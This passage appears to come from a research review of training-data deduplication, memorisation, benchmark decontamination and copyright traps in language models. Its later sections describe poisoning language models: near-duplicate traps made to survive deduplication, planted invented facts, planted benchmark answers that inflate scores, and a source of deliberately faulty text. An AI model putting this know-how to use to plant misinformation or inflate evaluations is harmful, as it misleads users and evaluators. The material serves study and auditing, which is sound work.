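A third approach uses embeddings to compare documents by meaning. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, uses a method called SemDeDup. The developers split each document into chunks of up to 512 tokens, computed an embedding for each chunk and averaged the embeddings. They then clustered the documents by embedding, so that they had to compare only those in the same cluster, and removed any whose embedding was too close to another's. Together with an earlier MinHash pass, this removed about 80% of their documents.

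Embeddings can catch paraphrases that share little wording, but because they average over a whole document, they miss short shared passages, as MinHash does. Paraphrases also add little to verbatim memorisation in the models tested so far, so removing them does little to prevent recitation. Shilov and colleagues suspect that matching wording more strictly would also improve training efficiency more than matching meaning would, but they have not tested this.

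### The 2021 experiment

Lee and colleagues gave the first clear evidence that deduplication reduces memorisation. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one deduplicated with MinHash, and one deduplicated with a suffix array. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that fell within a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

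| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Deduplicated with MinHash | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Deduplicated with a suffix array | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Copying fell roughly tenfold after one pass, and the models predicted unseen text about as well as before or better. But the count, like the suffix-array search, would entirely miss a recited passage with one wrong token in every 40, so the figures provide little evidence about near-verbatim copying.

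Some memorisation remained after deduplication. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of training texts that had duplicates, the original model closely reproduced the continuation over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but still copied these texts more than texts that never had duplicates. Lee and colleagues concluded that stricter deduplication may be needed to remove this tendency entirely.

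The corpora in the study had already been through simpler filters. C4's filter removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times. RealNews's filter compared only the first 100 characters of each article, which fails when two news sites open the same agency report differently. MinHash identified 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in RealNews as near-duplicates. About a quarter of the documents it removed from C4 had no 50-token match, so the suffix array alone would have missed them.

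### Open corpora in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often combine several methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes three stages of deduplication for text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Stage | Text removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | n/a | 38.7 billion |
| Hashes of whole documents | Identical documents | 12.8 billion |
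| MinHash | Nearly identical documents | 9.8 billion |
| Suffix arrays | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |

The last stage removed few whole documents but 14% of the text. Its threshold of 500 bytes is roughly 110 tokens of English, about twice the one Lee and colleagues used, so it misses more short repeats. The developers partly compensated by also deleting short stretches between two repeated passages. For example, if two copies of a 300-token passage differ by one word in the middle, this stage deletes that word along with the repeated text on either side. A repeated passage of 80 tokens would still survive because it is below the threshold.

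Scale creates another gap. Because one suffix array for a whole corpus is so large, developers usually divide the corpus into parts, called shards, and search each separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, point out that copies in different shards never meet. The *Olmo 3* developers used 57 shards for the last stage. If 100 documents share a passage, fall into the shards at random, and each shard keeps one copy, the expected number of copies left is

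$$57\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{56}{57}\right)^{100}\right) \approx 47$$

A passage with 1,000 copies would keep 57. These are exact copies, which a search of the whole corpus would have reduced to one.

To count copies across a whole corpus, Wang and colleagues split documents at line and sentence breaks and hash each piece. Before hashing, they replace numbers with a placeholder, so that "Tickets cost £12" and "Tickets cost £15" count as the same text. They leave numbers in program code alone, because changing a constant can change what the code does. This method catches many template pages, but a piece with a changed name still gets a different hash, and so does a repeat that begins in the middle of a piece.

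By this count, repetition is still very common after MinHash. In the corpus that Wang and colleagues analysed, lines that occurred more than once made up 46% of the text, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11%. The most common were menus, licences and advertisements, while text with only two to four copies included quotations and ordinary paragraphs. The researchers therefore keep more copies of short or rare repeats than of long or common ones, and their models performed best overall in the comparisons they ran. This rule is sensible for training a capable model but less reassuring for privacy, because a private record with three copies is the kind of rare repeat whose copies it tends to keep.

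Developers also put repetition back on purpose, so a model whose documentation says "deduplicated" may still have trained on some texts more than once. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a search for near-duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and gives control over later repetition as the most important benefit. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, keeps one document per cluster of near-duplicates but records the cluster's size and later uses it to decide how often to repeat the document. The *Olmo 3* training mix contains 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages drawn from a pool of 34 billion, so the model trained on that text about 4.5 times on average.

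### How many near-duplicates remain

The best figures for near-duplicate passages come from Shilov and colleagues' search of SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already halved its size by removing near-identical documents. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences of 100 tokens that each still occurred about 1,000 times, and searched for other sequences within a Levenshtein distance of 50 from each.

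In addition to its 1,000 exact copies, each sequence had on average about 4,000 near-duplicates within a distance of 14 and more than 20,000 within a distance of 50. Counting only replaced tokens (Hamming distance) gives lower totals, about 3,000 sequences within a distance of 20 and 8,000 within 40.

The paper defines Levenshtein distance in single characters in its main text but in single tokens in its methods section. Tokens must be right, because the researchers compared windows of 100 tokens and describe a distance of 10 as a change to 10% of the tokens. Changing ten characters would be a much smaller edit, which might affect only two or three words.

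Shilov and colleagues chose these sequences because they were heavily repeated, and assumed that such sequences would have the most near-duplicates. They do not expect randomly chosen text to have many. Even so, the corpus contains many heavily repeated sequences, with over 700,000 occurring at least 1,000 times and over 50 million at least 100 times. The totals are also extrapolated from a scan of only 5% of the corpus, but this is unlikely to have distorted the averages much because the documents are in random order.

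They then estimated how many of the near-duplicates would survive the removal of 50-token matches. About 2,500 per sequence remained within a distance of 20, and about 6,000 within 30. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because they compared each near-duplicate only with the original sequence, whereas a real search would also find some that match one another. Removing 20-token matches eliminated many more, but thousands remained at distances of 20 to 50.

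Deduplication can remove nearly all the exact copies of a passage but leave thousands of altered ones. If 2,500 altered copies remained and each had 0.3 of the effect of an exact copy on memorisation, together they would have the effect of 750 exact copies. This estimate is rough at best, because nobody has measured the effect with more than nine near-duplicates at a time.

The earlier count in the Pile is consistent with this. Shilov and colleagues sampled sequences that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times and found that almost 30% had a near-duplicate with at most four replaced tokens. About 15% had one that differed by a single token. Both shares are lower bounds because the search excluded altered versions that occurred only once.

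Much near-duplicate text comes from templates. Lee and colleagues found parking-service pages that differed only in their opening words and the name of the nearby restaurant, and flight advertisements that differed only in details such as the cities, months and number of flights a week. The largest cluster of near-duplicates in C4 contained 250,933 documents. Other near-duplicates come from quotations and from versions of laws, licences and news reports.

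### Deleting memorised text and training again

If near-duplicates matter this much, deleting the exact copies of a memorised passage should often fail to prevent a model from reciting it. Liu and colleagues, the group that made models reconstruct a text from noisy versions, tested this in pretraining:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages.
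2. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded each case where it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the corpus.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and gave it the same prompts.

They repeated the last two steps with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token window that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a memorised sequence.

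| Shortest match that triggered deletion | Share of the corpus kept | Memorised sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

The results hardly depended on model size, although the smallest model still completed 48% of its sequences after exact filtering. They were also stable when Liu and colleagues repeated the training. Over five runs with the exact filter, the models completed an average of 41% of the sequences. The specific sequences they completed varied more. Only 23% were completed in all five runs, so for many sequences, chance in training determines whether a model completes them.

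A 25-token completion is half the length that Cooper accepts as evidence of extraction, and some short endings are easy to guess. The group therefore also tested 100-token sequences, with 50 tokens to complete. After exact filtering, the new model still completed 43% of them. The usual threshold for deduplication is a 50-token match, but the paper gives two different completion rates for a filter that removed those matches, 8% and 14%. The 8% figure is identical to a result from the shorter sequences, so it is probably a copying error.

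#### What the models still completed

Much of the text left after exact filtering had survived in other versions. One example was the opening of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting that version leaves the ordinary wording in thousands of other documents. Other examples were standard notices from genealogy sites, study guides and essay-writing services, where only a name or title changes from page to page.

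Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for near-duplicates of six randomly chosen sequences, two for each of the three weaker filters, and found some within 20 token edits of every sequence. The search took a lot of compute, and six sequences are too few to estimate what share of the 40% is due to near-duplicates, but the result was the same each time.

With the 5-token filter, nearly everything left was a pattern that a model can continue without having memorised it, such as the alphabet, a multiplication table or a list of US states in order. As the filter became stricter, a model trained on different data could complete a growing share of the remaining sequences, which supports this reading. The last 1% is therefore mostly not a failure of the filter, since a competent model would still write "10 × 5 = 50" after "10 × 4 = 40" however much text was deleted.

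### How strict to make the filter

The 10-token filter looks like the best trade-off in the table. It cut the share of completed sequences from 40% to 2.6% while removing under 2% of the corpus. A five-token filter removed another 29%, mostly harmless patterns. But the 10-token filter had the unusual advantage of searching only for matches with sequences that an earlier model had already memorised, which requires the developer to train the model twice. Applied to every repeated run of ten tokens in a corpus, the same rule would delete stock phrases, addresses and book titles.

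General filters have to be more cautious. Removing passages from the middle of documents can leave text that no longer makes sense, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may delete a quotation's attribution but leave the quotation. Wang and colleagues report that when the developers of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn, tried keeping only one copy of each repeated line, they got worse models than with MinHash alone.

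A reasonable compromise is to run ordinary deduplication on the whole corpus, then search more strictly for variants of the texts the model must not reproduce, such as customer records or licensed books. Shilov and colleagues' scan shows roughly how much computation the stricter search needs. They slid a 100-token window along the text one token at a time, and calculated the Levenshtein distance only when the window shared at least 50 tokens with a target. Checking 5% of SlimPajama against their selected sequences took 96 hours on 80 processors. That much computation is practical for a few hundred passages but not for every passage in a corpus.

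Deduplication alone can't make sensitive data safe. Noor and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a single copy of a phone number sometimes reproduces it. Lee and colleagues say that passwords and medical records should never be in training data.

### Removing test questions

Near-duplicates cause a related problem in benchmarks. If a model has trained on the questions, its score partly measures memory, so developers check for overlaps between the benchmark and the training data, a process called decontamination. Suppose a 25-word question, about 150 characters long, appears in the training data with its 13th word changed. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. Some well-known decontamination rules, as Shilov and colleagues describe them, would give different results for this question.

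| Developers' rule for a contaminated question | Result for the altered question |
|---|---|
| GPT-3: shares a run of 13 words with the training data | Missed, since the longest run is 12 |
| PaLM: at least 70% of its eight-word runs occur there | Missed, since 10 of 18 do (56%) |
| GPT-4: any of three random 50-character excerpts occurs there | Usually caught |
| Llama 2: over 20% of its tokens are in shared runs of at least ten, with up to four mismatches allowed | Caught, since two 12-word runs cover 24 of its 25 words |

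The Llama 2 rule flags the question because it counts shorter runs than the GPT-3 rule and requires them to cover only a fifth of the text. But a looser rule can also flag too much. Even the 13-word rule flagged up to 90% of GPT-3's benchmarks as possibly contaminated.

Lee and colleagues found that over 14% of the test articles in RealNews had a near-duplicate in the training data. They also found that, on a benchmark of single news sentences, Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10 on test sentences with near-duplicates in training and 24 on the rest. Some of that gap may be because repeated sentences are simpler, but it is large enough to change how models rank.

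### Forgetting a cluster of records

When a person asks a company to delete their data, or a court orders a book removed, the company may try unlearning instead of retraining. Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by how closely its result resembles a model retrained without the text. Liu and colleagues' experiment undermines that standard. They retrained a model from scratch without the deleted sequences, and it still completed 40% of them, so an unlearning method that matched retraining perfectly would have the same fault.

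Shilov and colleagues argue that unlearning should act on groups of related texts. To unlearn a record, a company would first search the training data for its near-duplicates, then unlearn the whole cluster, and finally test the model with prompts taken from several versions. It would still have to decide where the cluster ends. A distance limit wide enough to cover every version of a patient's letter might also include letters to other patients that follow the same template. For a private record, grouping texts by the name or number they contain may work better than grouping them by overall wording.

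### Differential privacy and related records

Differential privacy takes another route. It does not look for repeats but limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The developer caps the adjustment that each training example can make to the weights and adds random noise to the total. A training method *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of outcomes *S*,

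$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether a given record was in the data. With ε = 2, including the record can make an outcome at most *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely.

The differential privacy guarantee covers one record, but near-duplicates are separate records. Removing a text and its near-duplicates removes *k* records, and each removal can change the probability of a given output by up to a factor of *e*^ε. The limit for the whole group is therefore *e*^(kε), so the group's ε is *k* times that of one record. For an original with four near-duplicates and ε = 2, the group's ε is 10. The limit rises from about 7.4 to about 22,000, which is too loose to guarantee much.

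Most practical versions also allow a small probability δ that the limit fails, and this grows as well, to at most

$$k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

With δ = 10⁻⁶, the δ for the group of five is about 0.015. These are worst-case limits, and a model may leak far less about the five records. The cap and the noise still weaken memorisation of each copy.

A developer can restore the original guarantee by treating all versions of a record as one unit and capping their combined adjustment to the model. This is straightforward when every record carries a customer number, but the cap limits what the model can learn from people who have many records. Web text has no such label, so the developer would first have to find the near-duplicates, and the guarantee would cover only the clusters that the search identified correctly.

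## Near-duplicate marker texts that reveal whether a work was trained on

Near-duplicates that survive deduplication are a problem for developers, but they can help authors find out whether a company trained on their work. An author can plant an artificial text, called a copyright trap, in the work. If the company's model later predicts the trap better than comparable texts it has never trained on, the work was probably in the training data. Mapmakers and dictionary editors used the same idea earlier. They added a street or word that did not exist, and a rival who reproduced it had evidently copied them.

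### Why the first traps needed a thousand copies

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, using CroissantLLM (1.3 billion weights), which a partner team trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Two existing methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a whole book did little better than guessing on this model (AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52). The researchers generated traps with Llama-2 7B, planted each in a different public-domain book, and kept similar texts out of training for comparison. The table gives the AUC of the test that divides the model's loss by a second model's loss.

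| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Only long traps with very many copies were clearly detectable. Less predictable traps were easier to detect. Among traps with 100 tokens and 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

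A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, more than the average length of the books in the study (98,000). The copies are also easy to remove, because a search for repeated 50-token passages would find them and could leave just one. Traps with one copy had an AUC of only 0.55. Meeus and colleagues reply that most developers deduplicate whole documents, which leaves traps in place, and that searching for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. That reply has weakened since 2024, because the developers of Olmo 3, for example, now remove both duplicate documents and repeated passages.

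### Traps that vary from copy to copy

Later in 2024, Shilov and colleagues proposed near-duplicate traps to get around deduplication. They made 100 traps of 100 tokens each and planted each one in a different book, along with nine edited versions of it. They then trained the already trained CroissantLLM on the 100 books for one more pass and compared its scores on the traps with its scores on 100 traps it had not seen.

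| Version of the trap | AUC, edits at random positions | AUC, edits evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 tokens replaced in each edited copy | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 replaced | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 8 replaced | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 16 replaced | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 32 replaced | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| One copy | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Four evenly spaced replacements are enough to avoid detection by a search for matching 50-token sequences, because at most 48 original tokens lie between neighbouring replacements. The author can run the test with the original alone, because averaging the model's scores over all ten versions worked no better.

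The absolute numbers are a poor guide to pretraining. Ten exact copies of a 100-token trap gave an AUC of 0.90 in the later test, but only 0.55 when they were included in CroissantLLM's original training data. The later test used 8.7 million tokens instead of 3 trillion, and batches of six sequences instead of 7,680. The comparison between edited and exact copies may still carry over to pretraining. In the 2026 tests on GPT-Neo, a copy with five tokens replaced had nearly 0.8 of the effect of an exact copy. At that rate, about 1,250 edited copies would have the same effect as 1,000 exact ones, but nobody has checked this by planting near-duplicate traps in a model's pretraining data.

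Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found evidence of the underlying effect in pretraining. In *Train Once, Answer All*, they trained OLMo-2 models from scratch on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments within the same training run. One repeated the work of Liu and colleagues on reconstructing a text from altered versions. The model with 1.5 billion weights completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although it had never trained on exact copies of them.

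### Rephrased texts and invented facts

Later methods avoid repeating an unrelated passage by marking the work's own wording or adding invented facts. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model rephrase each document several times, slightly favouring a set of words that depends on a secret key, with a different key for each version. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. To test a suspect model, the author measures its perplexity on each published document and subtracts its average perplexity on the private versions. If the result is consistently negative over hundreds of documents, the suspect model has probably trained on the published ones.

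The group tested this by continuing to pretrain Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four rephrased benchmarks. For all four, the p-value was below 0.001, meaning that if the model had not trained on them, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Standard membership tests on individual questions did no better than guessing. The method adds up many tiny differences, so it suits a large collection such as a newspaper archive better than a single poem. In this test, about 600 questions were enough for a clear result.

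This method's success also supports the earlier finding that models retain wording. A model that learned only the meaning of a text would predict the published and private versions equally well.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) use invented facts as markers in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. They made up a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and containing pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. Their test compares the suspect model's loss on the invented facts with its loss on 1,000 alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie from France. Exact copies of one document produced a somewhat stronger signal than varied documents, but the gap narrowed as the number of documents grew.

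Synonyms can also serve as markers. *LexiMark* (2025) describes a method that replaces some of a text's least predictable words with even less predictable synonyms. The method made training data easier to detect than earlier watermarks did, including in Pythia models after continued pretraining.

### Canaries for developers and auditors

Before releasing a model, a developer can plant canaries in its training data to measure how much it leaks. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared three kinds in their OLMo-2 models: random tokens, text generated by a language model, and tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. Rare tokens left the strongest trace, followed by generated text. Raising the number of copies of a rare-token canary from 1 to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk.

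They also tested a marker that leaves the text unchanged and instead adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The test later looks for a trace of that noise. It detected marked data more often than chance throughout training, most easily when the data came late. Only the developer can add such noise, so the method can help with an internal audit but not with an author's complaint.

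Most of these tests need the probability that the model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal to outside auditors. Cui and colleagues tested a model by asking it questions instead. They took OLMo-7B, which had already finished pretraining, and trained it on another 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents containing invented details about Heritage Pie, then fine-tuned it to answer trivia questions. The model gave the invented details correctly 76.5% of the time, far more often than random guessing would have. However, the documents were plentiful and came at the end of training, so the same number scattered through a full pretraining corpus would probably have a weaker effect.

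*Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports a test that also needs only a model's output. The test detected watermarked data in fine-tuned models on all four datasets tried, with extremely small p-values. Detection is easier after fine-tuning than after pretraining because the marked data makes up a much larger share of the training data.

### Filters, readability and deliberate removal

Developers filter out low-quality text, which could remove traps by accident. Shilov and colleagues argue that their traps resemble human writing, and that a filter strict enough to catch them would also discard useful text. Meeus and colleagues report that common filters did not affect their traps. However, the least predictable traps leave the strongest trace and are presumably also the most likely to be caught by a quality filter.

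Readers might object to traps as well. Meeus and colleagues propose hiding the traps in parts of a web page that browsers don't display, and confirmed that a crawler of the kind used by Common Crawl picks up such text. This works for a news site but not for a novel, because readers see all of a novel's text. Even on a news site, a developer's software could still discard the hidden text after the crawl.

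Rephrasing avoids strange passages but changes the author's prose. Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge rephrased versions of 40 abstracts the researchers had written. The researchers preferred four of the new versions, found 24 acceptable, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. Novelists and poets would probably accept fewer such changes to their work.

Shilov and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove traps is harder to stop. Cui and colleagues tested three filters on a small corpus containing planted markers. A search for long exact matches removed about half of the identical 100-token traps, and a comparison of whole documents removed none. The third filter, which looked for short sequences that were both unusually frequent and unusually hard or easy to predict, exposed identical traps and random strings but not the invented facts.

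Cui and colleagues did not include near-duplicate traps in this comparison. Such traps should pass the first two filters but might not pass the third, because a given five-token sequence would still occur in about 20 of 25 copies if four of 100 tokens were replaced in each edited copy.

Paraphrasing the training data removes traces of its wording more thoroughly. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on either original texts or reworded versions, then ran membership tests with the originals. The best test's AUC on Wikipedia text fell from 0.90 to 0.75 after rewording, and to 0.57 when the researchers also removed names, numbers and headings. The models still answered questions about the content roughly as well as before.

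These figures come from a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed. When the researchers updated all the weights, the tests still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewording. Their experiments used text without traps, but a near-duplicate trap also depends on wording, so paraphrasing should weaken it too. Invented facts would be more likely to survive paraphrasing, unless the developer also removed names and numbers.

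### From a statistical signal to proof

An AUC describes how well a test works on average over many traps, but an author may have only one. With an AUC of 0.87, about 13% of unseen traps would on average score as more likely to have been trained on than the planted one, which is too many to support an accusation. By a standard approximation, averaging the scores of four different traps at this AUC would detect training about 80% of the time, with a 1% risk of a false accusation. At an AUC of 0.75, the same result would take about 12 traps.

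The risk of a false accusation is hard to calculate for ordinary text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with a hypothetical in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles all use that name. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can therefore lead to a false accusation.

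Random markers avoid this problem. The author prepares a set of candidates, publishes one at random and later ranks them all by the model's loss. If the model has not trained on the published marker, and nothing else in its training data depends on the choice, the chance that the marker ranks among the top *k* of *N* candidates is

$$P(\text{rank} \le k) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

With 1,000 candidates, a text has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues note that the original traps paper did not use this kind of ranking or calculate the risk of a false accusation. Near-duplicate traps could meet the condition if the author picked the original trap text at random and published edited copies of only that text.

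The marker should also be something that nobody would repeat. Invented facts are weaker markers because people may repeat them. Anyone who writes about Heritage Pie spreads the marker, and a model trained after 2025 could have learned about it from the research paper. Even a meaningless trap shows only that the text reached the model, and the text might have come from a pirated copy rather than the author's website.

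Rastogi and colleagues' method relies on the same kind of random choice. In their tests, it raised no false alarms on models that had not trained on the marked texts, or on unseen texts marked with the same keys. But all these methods require the author to mark a work before publishing it, so they can't help with books already published.

Courts may not need such tests. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. They expect technical evidence to matter more when a company admits nothing, but argue that membership tests alone would not be reliable enough. Zhang and colleagues consider long verbatim extraction another sound form of proof, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance.

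### Planted falsehoods and test answers

Slightly different copies of a false claim could survive deduplication and leave a trace in a model, as copies of a marker can. Shilov and colleagues warn that someone could use similar techniques to spread targeted misinformation through language models. The Heritage Pie experiment is direct evidence that this can work on a small scale, since the model repeated an invented claim as fact even after further fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues reply that their markers would be invisible to a website's visitors and would affect only unauthorised scrapers. But people who later use a scraper's model could also receive the false answer.

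Planted benchmark answers could make a model look more capable than it is. Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions with their answers to a model's pretraining data. Four copies of each raised the score by only about one percentage point, because the model forgot most of what it had learned from them. With 144 copies, the score rose by 19 points. They used repeated copies and did not measure how much altered versions would raise the score.

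Planted text that keeps changing is also hard to trace. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately faulty text that generates new material for every request. The researchers collected 2,000 of its documents and looked for distinctive strings they could use to track its spread across the web. Every error they confirmed by hand occurred only once, so searching for it could lead only back to the source, and the strings that recurred came from genuine material such as software licences. The same variety probably limits the harm, because a model is much less likely to memorise a false statement that appears only once in its training data.
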